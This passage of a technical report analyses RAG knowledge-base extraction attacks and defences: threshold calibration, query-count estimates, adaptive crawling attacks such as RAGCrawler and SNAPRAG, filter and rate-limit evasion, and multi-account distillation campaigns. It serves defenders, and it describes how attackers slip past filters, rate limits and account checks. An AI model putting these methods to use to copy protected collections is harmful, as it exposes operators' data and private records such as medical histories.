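Here s⁺ is the score of the right passage, the sum runs over the scores sⱼ of all passages, including the right one, and t is a constant called the temperature. Adding 0.3 to every score multiplies the top and bottom of the fraction by exp(0.3/t), which cancels, so the loss stays the same. Training of this kind rewards a gap between the scores of right and wrong passages, regardless of whether the wrong ones score 0.1 or 0.7.

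The temperature determines how large the gap has to be. If t is 0.01, a gap of 0.05 gives the right passage exp(5), or about 148, times the weight of a wrong one. A model can then rank passages very well even if nearly all its scores fall in a narrow band near the top of the scale. The results for e5-large-v2 fit this, since almost all of the 1,000 nearest passages scored above 0.75.

An operator who changes the embedding model but keeps the old threshold can therefore end up with a filter that is too strict or too loose. Moving a threshold of 0.75 from e5-large-v2 to all-MiniLM-L6-v2 would cut off many genuine questions, and users would soon complain. Moving a threshold of 0.6 from all-MiniLM-L6-v2 to e5-large-v2 would probably leave a filter that removes almost nothing. Nobody would complain, because the answers would be fine, and the operator might not notice for months that the knowledge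 base had lost its protection.

### Setting a threshold from scores

The remedy is to measure how genuine questions score on the system in question. Write s⁺ again for the score between a genuine question and the passage that answers it, and ε for the share of these pairs that the operator is willing to lose. The threshold is then

τ = the largest value for which at most a share ε of the scores s⁺ lie below τ

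In statistical terms τ is the ε-quantile of the genuine scores. With distances, the maximum distance is the (1 − ε)-quantile.

Suppose the firm with the travel rules takes 200 questions from its logs, and a staff member finds the passage that answers each one. The firm also writes 200 off-topic probes and 100 on-topic ones, and records the highest score any passage gets for each probe. Plotting the three sets of scores on one axis shows how far they overlap. The results below are invented.

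| Threshold | Genuine pairs lost (of 200) | Off-topic probes that retrieve something (of 200) | On-topic probes that retrieve something (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 4 | 90 | 100 |
| 0.35 | 10 | 36 | 99 |
| 0.40 | 22 | 10 | 97 |
| 0.45 | 44 | 2 | 91 |
| 0.50 | 76 | 0 | 78 |

If the firm accepts losing 5% of the genuine pairs, it sets the threshold at 0.35. This stops 82% of the off-topic probes but almost none of the on-topic ones. A threshold of 0.50 would stop every off-topic probe, but it would lose 38% of the genuine pairs and still let through 78% of the on-topic probes.

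Before settling on 0.35, the firm should look at which ten pairs it loses. Suppose 40 of the 200 questions have fewer than five words, and seven of the ten lost pairs are among them. The loss is then 17.5% for short questions and under 2% for the rest. If the firm rewrites short questions before the search, as the railway system does with follow-ups, their scores may rise. Suppose that at 0.40 the firm lost 15 short questions and seven longer ones before rewriting, and that rewriting recovers 12 of the short ones. The firm could then use the stricter threshold and still lose ten pairs, the same 5% as at 0.35, while letting through only ten off-topic probes instead of 36.

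Two hundred pairs give only a rough estimate. With ten losses out of 200, a 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 3% to 9%, so a check on fresh questions is worthwhile. The loss per question can also be higher than the loss per pair when an answer needs two passages. If each passage has an independent 5% chance of falling below the threshold, almost 10% of such questions lose at least one. The railway engineers often asked questions like this that combined distant parts of a specification.

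The source of the pairs also matters. To train and test the retriever, Russo and colleagues had 15 engineers write 665 questions, each in response to a randomly chosen passage on the screen. Another operator could use such a set for calibration, but people who can see a passage tend to borrow its words, so their questions probably score higher than those of someone who doesn't know what the documents say. Logged questions avoid this problem, provided that staff search the whole collection for the right passage. If they pick it from the retriever's top results, the sample will leave out the pairs that score worst.

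The next step is the red teaming that Zeng and colleagues recommend. The testers should run complete attacks, including on-topic ones, and count what they recover, because the share of single probes that pass is a weak measure of how much a long series collects. If an on-topic attack still copies too much, raising the threshold is a poor solution, since it blocks genuine questions at a similar rate. The firm should repeat the measurement whenever it changes the embedding model, the passage length or a large part of the documents. If it keeps the labelled questions, repeating the measurement mostly means recomputing the scores.

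### Checking a published calibration

He et al. calibrated a threshold in a similar way for their test of the SECRET attack. They measured the distance between question and dialogue for 1,000 pairs, 100 for each of the ten dialogues, and the mean was 0.857. They then set the maximum distance at 0.8 to avoid blocking relevant documents.

That choice does the opposite, because a maximum distance of 0.8 is below the mean and so rejects the typical genuine pair. If a maximum of 0.85 loses about half of the pairs, as they estimated, 0.8 must lose at least as many. How many more it loses depends on the spread of the distances, which we can illustrate by assuming they follow a normal distribution.

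| Assumed standard deviation | Genuine pairs lost at 0.8 | Maximum distance that loses only 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 87% | 0.94 |
| 0.10 | 72% | 1.02 |

A threshold that actually let relevant documents through would therefore have been much looser than 0.8 or 0.85. Since 0.85 weakened SECRET only slightly, a looser threshold would have weakened it even less. Because of the calibration error, the results overstate how much the defence harms answer quality, but not how strong the attack is.

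The sample is also effectively smaller than 1,000 pairs, because questions about the same dialogue tend to have similar distances. If the correlation within a dialogue is ρ and each dialogue has m questions, the effective sample size is the number of pairs divided by 1 + (m − 1)ρ. With ρ = 0.3 and m = 100, the divisor is 30.7, so 1,000 pairs provide about as much information as 33 independent ones. Ten questions about each of 100 dialogues would have provided as much as about 270 independent pairs at the same ρ.

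It is also unclear whether the distances are squared. He and colleagues call them Euclidean, but some search libraries, such as Faiss, return the square under that name, because it gives the same ranking and saves a calculation. This doesn't affect the comparison of 0.8 with 0.857, as long as both are on the same scale. It does affect the conversion to cosines:

| Stated distance | Cosine if not squared | Cosine if squared |
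|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.60 |
| 0.85 | 0.64 | 0.575 |
| 0.857 | 0.63 | 0.57 |

It is also unclear whether the 1.2 at the end of Zeng and colleagues' range is a plain or a squared distance. The minimum cosine is 0.28 if it is plain and 0.40 if it is squared. An operator can check which distance their own software reports by comparing a single pair of texts. If the vectors have length 1 and their cosine is c, a reported value of 2 − 2c is a squared distance.

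### Thresholds that adapt to the query

Because short questions score lower than long ones, a threshold can be adjusted to each query, for example by keeping every passage that scores at least 80% of the best score for that query. This removes weak passages from a good result, but it doesn't stop off-topic probes, because the best passage always passes. A relative threshold therefore needs a fixed minimum as well. In the earlier example of the travel rules, the best scores were 0.74 for the employee and 0.24 for the off-topic probe, so the cut-offs would be 0.592 and 0.192. With those cut-offs, the rule keeps two passages for the employee and three for the attacker.

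Another approach compares the best score with how the same query scores against the knowledge base in general. The system scores the query against a random sample of passages, takes their mean μ and standard deviation σ, and computes

z = (best score − μ) / σ

Suppose a short genuine question has a best score of 0.42, with μ = 0.15 and σ = 0.05, and a long off-topic paragraph has a best score of 0.44, with μ = 0.28 and σ = 0.04. No fixed score threshold can admit only the question, because the paragraph scores higher. But z is 5.4 for the question and 4.0 for the paragraph, so a minimum z of 4.5 admits only the question.

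The right minimum for z depends on the size of the collection. If scores follow a normal distribution, the best of 10,000 unrelated passages will on average score almost 3.9 standard deviations above the mean by chance, and more in a larger collection. The operator would have to calibrate the minimum with genuine questions and probes, as with a plain score. A minimum z would not help against on-topic attacks either, because their questions stand out from the background as clearly as a user's do.

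Borderline passages could be rescored with a reranker, a model that processes the question and a passage together. This is slower than comparing two ready-made vectors but usually measures relevance better. Zeng and colleagues tried a reranker as a defence and found almost no effect on leakage, but they used it only to reorder the two retrieved passages, so both still reached the language model. Setting a minimum reranker score would remove low-scoring passages. It might also keep low-cosine answers to short questions, if the first search passes those answers on to the reranker.

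## How many queries does it take to copy a knowledge base?

The more queries an attacker needs to copy a knowledge base, the better a rate limit protects it. The number of queries needed depends mainly on N, the number of passages in the knowledge base, and k, the number returned per query.

### The minimum and the random estimate

If each query returns at most k passages, copying all N passages takes at least N/k queries. For 10,000 passages and k = 5, the minimum is 2,000 queries. An attacker could reach this minimum only by never retrieving the same passage twice, which is hardly possible without seeing the documents.

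For a more realistic estimate, suppose that each query returns k passages picked at random. One query misses a given passage with probability 1 − k/N, and q queries all miss it with probability (1 − k/N) to the power q. The expected coverage is then

coverage = 1 − (1 − k/N)^q ≈ 1 − exp(−qk/N)

Solving for the number of queries gives

q = (N/k) × ln( 1 / (1 − coverage) )

In the example, the attacker has half of the passages after about 1,390 queries, 90% after about 4,600 and 99% after about 9,200. Getting all of them takes about 19,600 queries on average. Progress slows because a growing share of the returned passages are repeats. An attacker who already has a share c of the knowledge base gains on average k(1 − c) new passages per query, which is 2.5 at half coverage and 0.5 at 90%. At any stage, halving the number of missing passages takes about 1,390 queries.

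### Why some passages are harder to reach

Retrievers don't pick passages at random. A passage with a general summary of a disease may be among the top matches for hundreds of different questions, while a passage about a rare side effect comes up only when someone asks about it. Write pᵢ for the chance that a single query returns passage i. The chances add up to k, and the expected coverage becomes

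coverage ≈ 1 − (1/N) × Σ exp(−q pᵢ)

For a given q and k, this is highest when all the pᵢ are equal, because the exponential curve is convex. The random estimate is therefore the best an attacker can expect from queries that ignore earlier answers. Any unevenness slows the attack, especially towards the end. The table shows how many queries the attacker needs if half of the passages in the example account for 90% of everything the retriever returns.

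| Share copied | Without repeats | Random passages | Uneven retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1,000 | 1,390 | 1,930 |
| 90% | 1,800 | 4,600 | 16,100 |
| 99% | 1,980 | 9,200 | 39,100 |

Unevenness of this kind barely delays the first half but more than triples the cost of reaching 90%.

In *LeakDojo*, Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2026) measured how often real attacks retrieve the same documents again. They ran six attacks on four collections, with 200 queries each and k = 5, so an attack could retrieve at most 1,000 distinct documents. The table shows what percentage of that maximum two of the attacks retrieved when the system used Gemini 3 Flash as its language model. One attack sends random web text, as Zeng and colleagues did in 2024. The other is an adaptive attack from *Pirates of the RAG* (Di Maio, Cosci and colleagues, 2024). The random estimate comes from the formula above.

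| Collection | Documents | Random estimate | Random web text | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NFCorpus (medical) | 3,633 | 87 | 37.2 | 50.5 |
| SciFact (scientific) | 5,183 | 91 | 37.7 | 52.9 |
| FiQA (financial) | 57,638 | 99 | 67.7 | 65.4 |
| Enron emails | 577,401 | 99.9 | 87.4 | 88.4 |

Chance explains few of these repeats. In 1,000 random draws from FiQA's 57,638 documents, less than 1% would be repeats, but about a third of the documents that both attacks retrieved from it were repeats. The adaptive attack clearly outperformed web text on just the two small collections. On the larger ones, the attacker gained almost nothing from planning, at least in the first 200 queries.

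### How adaptive attacks use earlier answers

The attack by Di Maio and colleagues keeps a list of topics found in the text it has already extracted, each with a relevance score. A language model on the attacker's computer writes new queries about the topics with high scores. When a topic leads to passages that the attacker already has, its score falls, and the attack ends when every score is zero. The attacker doesn't need to know the size of the knowledge base, because the share of repeats is a rough measure of progress. If retrieval were random, an attacker who found that 60% of returned passages were repeats would have about 60% of the collection. If some passages are easier to reach than others, they are overrepresented among the repeats, so the true share is lower and the attacker may stop too early.

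Zhang and colleagues also ran this attack for up to 6,000 queries. They do not name the collection used in the longer run, but it was probably NFCorpus, which they used in the accompanying test of query budgets. The last two columns below are based on that assumption.

| Queries | Measured coverage | Random estimate | New documents per 100 queries since the previous row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 30.4% | 50% | 221 |
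| 1,000 | 47.0% | 75% | 121 |
| 2,000 | 62.7% | 94% | 57 |
| 3,000 | 72.9% | 98% | 37 |
| 4,000 | 78.2% | 99.6% | 19 |
| 5,000 | 82.2% | 99.9% | 15 |
| 6,000 | 83.7% | almost 100% | 5 |

By the end, the attacker needed about 18 queries for each new document, up from fewer than one at the start. The retriever's settings included a minimum similarity score of 0.75, so some queries may also have returned fewer than five documents, which would have slowed the attack without stopping it.

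A loose query limit does little to protect a small knowledge base, because the attacker has most of the documents before reaching the limit. Cutting an attacker's total from 6,000 queries to 3,000 would have kept about 11% of this collection from being copied, while cutting it from 1,000 to 500 would have protected 17%.

### Planning with a graph

*Connect the Dots* (Yao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes RAGCrawler, an attack designed to keep finding new documents for longer. It builds a graph of the things mentioned in the answers and the relationships between them. Suppose the target is a technical support system, and the graph contains a fix for most known faults but none for a particular storage fault. The missing fix is probably in a document the attacker has not reached, so the attacker asks about it next. Like IKEA, RAGCrawler uses only ordinary questions.

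The researchers tested it on four knowledge bases of 1,000 documents each, with k = 10 and four different language models. After 1,000 queries, average coverage was 66.8%, compared with 46.1% for IKEA and 9.6% for RAG-Thief. A document counted as covered if the retriever returned it for a query that the system did not refuse.

With k = 10, 1,000 queries return as many as 10,000 passages, ten times the size of the collection. If these were drawn at random, they would cover practically the whole collection. The remaining third must therefore have been hard to reach, and some of it remained so. The next table gives the number of queries RAGCrawler needed to reach each level of coverage, up to a cap of 5,000, when the system used Llama 3.1 8B.

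| Collection | 50% | 70% | 80% | 90% | Coverage after 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NFCorpus | 200 | 595 | 1,011 | 1,753 | 97.7% |
| HealthCareMagic | 209 | 568 | 983 | 2,434 | 94.1% |
| SciDocs (scientific papers) | 457 | 1,163 | 1,784 | 3,330 | 93.6% |
| TREC-COVID (COVID-19 research) | 1,107 | 4,040 | not reached | not reached | 72.5% |

Under the random estimate, raising coverage from 0% to 50% takes 69 queries, as does raising it from 80% to 90%, because each step halves the uncopied portion. On HealthCareMagic, RAGCrawler needed 209 queries for the first step and 1,451 for the second.

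IKEA at first covered two of the collections almost as fast as RAGCrawler. It reached half of SciDocs after 493 queries, but another 4,500 brought it only to 56.0%. Good planning matters most when an attacker wants nearly everything, so a strict query limit removes much of the advantage of planning.

TREC-COVID may have been the hardest collection to copy because all its documents concern the same disease, so the same few can keep appearing in the top ten. Which documents an attack can reach also depends on the embedding model. When Yao and colleagues changed the retriever's embedding model, coverage of TREC-COVID after 1,000 queries rose from 49.4% to 76.5%, while coverage of HealthCareMagic fell from 80.7% to 72.8%. An operator therefore can't predict how fast an attack will go from N and k alone.

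### A guarantee for the attacker

The same paper contains a proof about how well an ideal greedy attacker can do with B queries. This attacker always sends the query expected to return the most new passages. The proof depends on the fact that a query's expected gain can only shrink as the attacker collects more passages, because each passage counts only once.

In outline, let OPT be the expected coverage of the best possible plan. Whatever the attacker already has, the B queries of the best plan would together close the gap to OPT. At least one of them must then close 1/B of the gap or more, and the greedy choice does at least as well. After B steps the remaining gap is therefore at most

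(1 − 1/B)^B × OPT ≤ OPT / e ≈ 0.37 × OPT

so the greedy attacker expects at least 63% of what the best plan would achieve. The full proof extends this argument to plans that change with the answers.

RAGCrawler does not have this guarantee, because the attacker cannot see which passages the system retrieved and the attack has to estimate the gain from how much its graph grows. The guarantee is also relative to the best possible plan, which may cover little if many passages are hard to reach. The proof assumes that the system treats each query independently of earlier ones, which is no longer true if the operator starts refusing an account's queries because of its history.

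### Comparing the attacks

*SNAPRAG* reports how many queries its attack, also called SNAPRAG, needed to copy half of each of five knowledge bases. The attack makes new queries by altering text it has already extracted so that the text's embedding moves away from those of earlier queries. Each knowledge base had 1,000 passages, but k varied from 3 to 10. The table compares the results with those of the other two attacks. A ratio of 3 means the attack needed three times as many queries as the random estimate.

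| Attack | Collection | Passages | k | Random estimate for half | Measured | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pirates of the RAG | probably NFCorpus | 3,633 | 5 | 504 | about 1,200 | 2.4 |
| RAGCrawler | NFCorpus | 1,000 | 10 | 69 | 200 | 2.9 |
| RAGCrawler | HealthCareMagic | 1,000 | 10 | 69 | 209 | 3.0 |
| RAGCrawler | SciDocs | 1,000 | 10 | 69 | 457 | 6.6 |
| RAGCrawler | TREC-COVID | 1,000 | 10 | 69 | 1,107 | 16 |
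| SNAPRAG | SciDocs | 1,000 | 10 | 69 | 208 | 3.0 |
| SNAPRAG | TREC-COVID | 1,000 | 10 | 69 | 219 | 3.2 |
| SNAPRAG | Neural Bridge (mixed subjects) | 1,000 | 5 | 139 | 453 | 3.3 |
| SNAPRAG | BioASQ (biomedical) | 1,000 | 3 | 231 | 997 | 4.3 |
| SNAPRAG | Wikipedia | 1,000 | 5 | 139 | 942 | 6.8 |

Raw query counts are misleading without the size of the knowledge base (N) and the number of passages returned per query (k). RAGCrawler used 1,107 queries and Pirates of the RAG used 1,200, but Pirates of the RAG covered 1,800 documents, while RAGCrawler covered only 500 with twice as many passages per query. In all ten cases, the attack took more queries than the random estimate. An operator can therefore use the estimate as a cautious forecast, although only the minimum of N/k queries is certain.

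The attacks also differ in what counts as a copy. For SNAPRAG, a passage counts when the stolen text scores above 0.5 on ROUGE-L against the original. When the researchers applied this test to RAGCrawler, it recovered at most 1% of the passages in any collection, although it had reached 38% to 84% of them. Like IKEA, RAGCrawler collects paraphrases, which can still be useful to a competitor. Yao and colleagues built substitute systems from RAGCrawler's answers, and these systems answered 38% to 53% of test questions and declined the rest.

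The same attack on the same kind of target can give different results. Yao and colleagues measured coverage of 54.2% for RAGCrawler on TREC-COVID with a small attacker model from the Qwen family. The comparison with SNAPRAG used the same attacker model, k and number of passages, but RAGCrawler reached 73.4%. Each group drew its own sample of 1,000 documents, which may explain part of the difference of 19 percentage points. Small differences between attacks are therefore weak evidence that one is better.

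### Refused and blocked queries

A query that produces no useful answer still counts towards a limit. If a share s of queries succeeds, and success has nothing to do with which passages the query retrieves, the random estimate becomes

coverage ≈ 1 − exp(−s q k/N)

and the attacker needs 1/s times as many queries. Zhang and colleagues found a similar rule in their measurements. The number of distinct passages leaked, as a share of the maximum, was close to the share of queries that triggered a leak multiplied by the share of distinct passages retrieved. With 200 queries to the Enron emails, Pirates of the RAG triggered a leak every time from Gemini 3 Flash and obtained about 883 emails. From DeepSeek-V3 it triggered one in only 12% of queries and obtained about 68. The choice of language model can thus matter as much as a large cut in the number of queries.

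Blocking is less effective when it stops only some of the queries. *SNAPRAG* tests its attack against Llama Guard 3, a safety filter that checks the query and retrieved passages together before they reach the language model, then checks the answer. Blocked queries counted towards the attacker's query budget. On the Wikipedia collection, the filter blocked 40.8% of 2,000 queries, but the attack still recovered 50.7% of the passages, compared with 68.5% without the filter. On the SciDocs collection, the filter blocked 1.2% of 1,000 queries, and the attack recovered 96.3% of the passages.

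The blocks on the Wikipedia collection reduced the attacker's recovery slightly more than the lost queries alone would explain. The attacker received 1,184 answers there. Without the filter, SNAPRAG had recovered 50.6% after 1,000 queries and 68.5% after 2,000, so it should have recovered at least 54% after 1,184. The filter may have blocked the same passages repeatedly, since it labelled about half of the blocked queries as hate, probably because of articles on historical conflicts. Blocks also left the attacker with less text for building new queries. A filter that reacts to the passages may also block genuine questions about them.

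An intent detector based on a language model flagged only 1.07% of RAGCrawler's ordinary questions, so blocking flagged queries would stop only about 11 in every 1,000. Suspending an account after its first flagged query would be more effective. If flags occurred independently, an attacker would have about a 66% chance of being flagged within 100 queries. Whether this is practical depends on how often the detector also flags genuine users.

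### What the queries cost

Cost is a weak barrier at this scale. Running RAGCrawler's own language model cost between $0.33 and $0.53 per collection. The attacker may also have to pay for the queries. Yao and colleagues cite a price of $20 per 1,000 requests for Google's Vertex AI Search. Covering 70% of a collection would cost between $11 and $81 at that price.

Where a service bills by token, an attack that uses fewer queries can cost more. *SNAPRAG* estimates that its attack costs between $7 and $12 to extract half of each collection, at prices of $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens. On the Wikipedia collection, the attack took 953 queries and cost $11.56. Pirates of the RAG took 1,610 queries but incurred only $10.98 in charges from the target system, because the answers it received were shorter.

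### Collections of millions of passages

In a very large collection, the number of queries limits the attacker more than repeated passages do. When qk is much smaller than N, the random estimate is close to qk/N, so coverage grows almost linearly with the number of queries. With k = 10, 1,000 queries can return at most 10,000 passages, which is ten times the size of the knowledge bases in the RAGCrawler experiments but only 0.2% of a collection of 5 million.

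*ALDEN* (Lyu, He and colleagues, 2026) shows the start of such a curve. Its attack estimates which topics the knowledge base contains and how common they are, then directs new queries to topics it has covered too little. With 250 queries and k = 3, it could retrieve at most 750 passages. In the untargeted test on medical dialogues, it retrieved between 594 and 688 distinct passages, depending on the language model, compared with 419 to 475 for Pirates of the RAG. If the knowledge base held all 200,000 dialogues in the dataset, 688 passages would be 0.34% of it.

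These counts of distinct passages may be too high, because the attack may have counted pieces of the same passage separately. The paper also gives totals that include repeats, and the highest is 1,714, although 250 queries can return at most 750 passages. The totals must therefore include text that the model repeated within an answer or that the attack split into pieces.

Copying half of a collection of 5 million passages would take at least 250,000 queries with k = 10, and about 347,000 under the random estimate. An attacker who needed three times the random estimate, as in the better results on small collections, would send about a million queries, which would cost $20,000 at the price Yao and colleagues cite. They argue that RAGCrawler can handle large collections because the work of reading each answer does not depend on N. But its graph would keep growing, and they tested it on at most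 2,000 documents.

Extrapolating from the small experiments to full collections is also unsafe. Yao and colleagues checked that their samples covered the same range of subjects as the full collections, but the samples have far fewer documents on each subject. TREC-COVID has about 171,000 documents, so each one in the sample of 1,000 stands for about 171 in the original. In the full collection, many more close neighbours could fill the ten places in each result, which could make some passages even harder to reach.

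Size protects the collection as a whole much better than it protects any one part. Suppose that 2,000 of the 5 million passages concern a single drug, and a rival wants only those. If the rival's questions retrieve only passages about the drug, N in the formulas becomes 2,000. The minimum for copying all of them is then 200 queries, and the random estimate for half is 139. Real questions would also retrieve some passages about other drugs and many repeats, but even at ten times the estimate, copying half of the material would take fewer than 1,400 queries.

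## How do query rate limits work, and what are their weak points and costs?

Under a rate limit, the number of queries an attacker needs determines how long the attack takes. If each query returns five passages at random, copying 90% of a knowledge base of 10,000 passages would take about 4,600 queries. At 100 queries a day per account, that is 46 days with one account or 2.3 days with twenty. The protection therefore depends more on how hard it is for one person to pose as many users than on how the system counts queries.

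### Fixed windows, sliding windows and token buckets

With a fixed window, the system counts each user's queries, refuses more once the count reaches the limit, and resets the count at a set time, such as midnight. This is easy to run, but users can exceed the intended rate around the reset. Under a limit of 100 a day, someone can send 100 queries just before midnight and 100 just after, for a total of 200 within a minute.

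A sliding window closes the gap by always counting the queries of the previous 24 hours. An exact count requires the system to store the time of every query. A cheaper version keeps two counters and estimates

recent queries = queries today + (1 − f) × queries yesterday

where f is the fraction of today that has passed. At 6 a.m. f is 0.25, so someone who sent 80 queries yesterday and 30 today counts as having sent 90 and may send ten more. The estimate assumes that yesterday's queries were evenly spread over the day.

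A token bucket limits a user's queries with permits, called "tokens" but unrelated to the tokens in a text. The bucket holds at most b permits and gains r permits per unit of time, and each query uses one. A user can therefore send at most b + rT queries in any period of length T.

Suppose the bucket holds b = 20 permits and refills at r = 100 a day, or one every 14.4 minutes. A nurse who starts work at 9:00 with a full bucket can ask 20 questions at once, but must then wait until 9:14 to ask another. By 17:00 the bucket has gained 33 more permits, so the nurse can ask at most 53 questions in a working day. An attacker's script can also run at night, so it can use all 100 permits added each day. Starting with a full bucket, it would take (4,600 − 20) / 100 = 45.8 days to send 4,600 queries.

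A small bucket with a steady refill therefore restricts the nurse more than the attacker's script. A larger bucket corrects much of this with little loss of protection. With b at 100, the nurse could ask 133 questions on a busy day, while the attacker would gain only 80 extra queries over the whole attack.

### Limits on bursts and limits on totals

Operators often introduce rate limits to prevent server overload. A per-minute limit is enough for that, but it does little against a patient attacker. The table shows the most queries one account can send under five limits.

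| Limit | In one minute | In 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| 10 a minute (sliding) | 10 | 432,000 |
| 100 a day (fixed window) | 200 | 3,100 |
| 100 a day (sliding window) | 100 | 3,000 |
| Token bucket, b = 20, r = 100 a day | 20 | 3,020 |
| 500 over the life of the account | 500 | 500 |

At 10 queries a minute, 4,600 queries take less than eight hours. The three daily limits allow very different numbers of queries in a minute but almost the same number in a month, so the choice between them affects the servers and users' convenience but not extraction.

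Song, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested a burst limit in *Graphs Don't Stay Secret*. They attacked GraphRAG, trying to recover all the relationships of one chosen entity, such as a person in the Enron emails, with at most ten queries. The system allowed each user ten queries a minute and blocked any query that shared too much of its wording with another in a window of five. The attacker stayed under the limit and put harmless questions between the attack queries.

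They scored the attack with F1, which combines precision (the share of the attacker's relationships that are correct) and recall (the share of the real relationships that the attacker found):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The limits lowered F1 from 66.1 to 65.2, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Song and colleagues conclude that such controls mainly delay an attack. The delay in this experiment was short, because attacking all 50 entities takes at most 500 queries. At the permitted rate, that is 50 minutes, or 100 minutes if the attacker sends one harmless question for every attack query.

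A daily limit also only slows the attacker. One account with 100 queries a day can send 36,500 in a year, well above the random estimate of 19,600 for copying every passage in the example. Only a limit on the total, over the life of an account or at least a year, stops the copying. Delay alone helps protect documents that lose their value with time. A price list copied over 46 days is partly out of date by the end, but a medical history remains just as sensitive.

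### What to count

Public chatbots count queries by internet address because this requires no login, but it is the least accurate method. Hundreds of people in an office or on a mobile network may share one address, and an attacker can rent many. With the newer IPv6 system, a single home connection usually has billions of billions of addresses, so an operator has to count queries per block of addresses.

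A limit per account still applies when a person changes networks, but one person can open several accounts. A limit per organisation removes the benefit of opening extra accounts within the same organisation. However, an employee who copies documents can then use up the allowance shared with colleagues who make few queries, and a firm of 500 people needs a much larger allowance than a firm of five.

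The operator also has to decide what counts as one unit of use. If a system splits a complicated question into five searches, a limit on questions allows five times as many retrievals as it appears to. Counting answer tokens better measures how much the attacker extracts. At OpenAI's default settings, a query can return 8,000 tokens of passages, so a daily allowance of 100,000 answer tokens would cover about 12 full copies of such results, or several hundred short answers. Attacks that collect paraphrases would get more from the same allowance because their answers are shorter.

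The system could also count the distinct passages it has returned to each account and cap the total. Someone who keeps asking about the same 50 passages would add only 50 to their total in a year, whereas an attacker constantly needs new passages. With a cap of 1,000 distinct passages per account, copying 90% of a collection of 10,000 passages would take at least nine accounts, however slowly the attacker worked. The cap could also block new employees, who may read widely in their first weeks for legitimate reasons.

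### One attacker with many accounts

The many accounts that Cohen and colleagues warned of don't have to work independently. A single program can collect all the answers and plan the next queries, so twenty accounts copy almost as fast as one account with twenty times the allowance. An attacker who needs q queries within D days, under a limit of L queries per account per day, needs

accounts = q / (L × D), rounded up

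An attacker who wants to make 4,600 queries in a week, with each account limited to 100 a day, needs seven accounts. If opening an account takes only an email address, seven cost next to nothing. If each requires a $20 subscription, they cost $140. If each requires a signed contract with a company whose identity the operator has checked, the attacker has to find seven such companies, and a court can hold them to the terms.

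Payment, identity checks and contracts make each additional account harder or more expensive to get. Payment adds little burden for genuine customers, who would pay once anyway, and it leaves a trail when several accounts use the same card. Checks on phone numbers or identity documents take some time and reduce the user's privacy, and an attacker can get round them with stolen or borrowed identities. Contracts suit business customers but are far too slow for a public help page. The operator also has to consider the easiest way to get access, because strict checks on paying customers achieve little if a free trial gives access to the same documents.

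The best-documented cases of copying through many accounts involve the outputs of language models rather than the contents of a knowledge base. In distillation, a developer trains one model on another's answers. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), three Chinese AI companies used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude. They bought access through resellers, one of which ran over 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the copying with other customers' requests. When Anthropic banned an account, a new one replaced it.

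Larger campaigns followed. Lawfare's *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* reports that Anthropic accused operators affiliated with Alibaba of generating 28.8 million exchanges through more than 25,000 accounts between April 22 and June 5, 2026. The Jerusalem Post's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models*, a Reuters story from September 2026, reports that the company attributes 151 million exchanges to Alibaba between May and July, with a peak of nearly 3 million a day from more than 3,500 accounts.

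| Period | Exchanges | Accounts | Average per account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Campaigns reported in February 2026 | 16 million | 24,000 | about 670 in total |
| April 22 to June 5, 2026 | 28.8 million | 25,000 | about 1,150 in total, or 26 a day |
| Busiest day, May to July 2026 | nearly 3 million | 3,500 | about 850 that day |

A limit of 100 exchanges a day would not have affected an account that sent an estimated 26 a day. The true figure was probably higher, since Anthropic may have banned many of the accounts partway through the period, but 26 is well below the limit. The same limit would have cut traffic on the busiest day by almost 90%. To restore that traffic, the operators would have needed about 30,000 accounts, not many more than the reseller's network had.

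Extracting half of a 5-million-passage collection takes a million queries, which 20,000 accounts could send in about two days at 26 queries a day each. Few collections would justify the effort, and most private ones are harder to reach. For example, a stranger cannot open 20,000 accounts on a hospital's internal system. The likelier threats there are one employee or one stolen password, and a limit per account works much better against either.

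When accounts are cheap, the operator has to work out which ones are linked. Anthropic noticed identical usage patterns, shared payment methods and coordinated timing across accounts. It has since tightened verification for educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, the routes that fraudulent accounts used most. In a joint advisory on Chinese distillation campaigns, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) advise AI companies to compare each account's usage with its subscription, look for new accounts that go straight to maximum use, and match activity across providers. According to the agencies, the copiers also bought premium subscriptions in bulk and shared them among teams of developers, so requiring payment was not enough to keep them out.

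Most of this advice also applies to retrieval systems, which can apply one limit to a whole group of linked accounts. However, the agencies also suggest subtly altering the answers to suspected copiers, which works badly for medical or legal systems. If the operator wrongly suspected a genuine user, that user would receive wrong information without knowing it.

### SecureDNA: a daily limit with auditing behind it

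SecureDNA is a working query service, and its operators want to keep its database secret. DNA manufacturers use it to check whether an order matches a known biological hazard. Each answer reveals something about the database, so someone who could send unlimited queries might learn many of its entries. Sherman, Romanik Romano and colleagues (2025), in *Analysis of the Security Design, Engineering, and Implementation of the SecureDNA System*, examined how its rate limit works.

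The servers record the time and size of each request under the identifier of the client's access token, a signed digital credential. They count the DNA sequences that the client has submitted over a sliding window of the previous 24 hours and compare the total with the client's limit. Because the limit applies to sequences, a client can't avoid it by packing many of them into one request.

The rate limit in the version of SecureDNA that Sherman and colleagues studied was weak because each client created its own token and wrote its own limit into it, which could be any 64-bit number. Clients could also create as many tokens as they liked. The SecureDNA team did not want to approve each token centrally because of the administrative work. A newer version checks for high limits, and the servers now enforce their own limits.

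SecureDNA's team told the researchers that its main defence is auditing. Software raises an alert when a client behaves unusually, and staff can then revoke a token, a certificate or an entire chain of certificates. Revoking a chain works well against a party with many accounts, because it cuts off everything that party has issued, including tokens nobody has examined. A retrieval service could do much the same by suspending all the accounts under one customer or payment card. The auditing software is not public, so it is hard for outsiders to judge how well it works.

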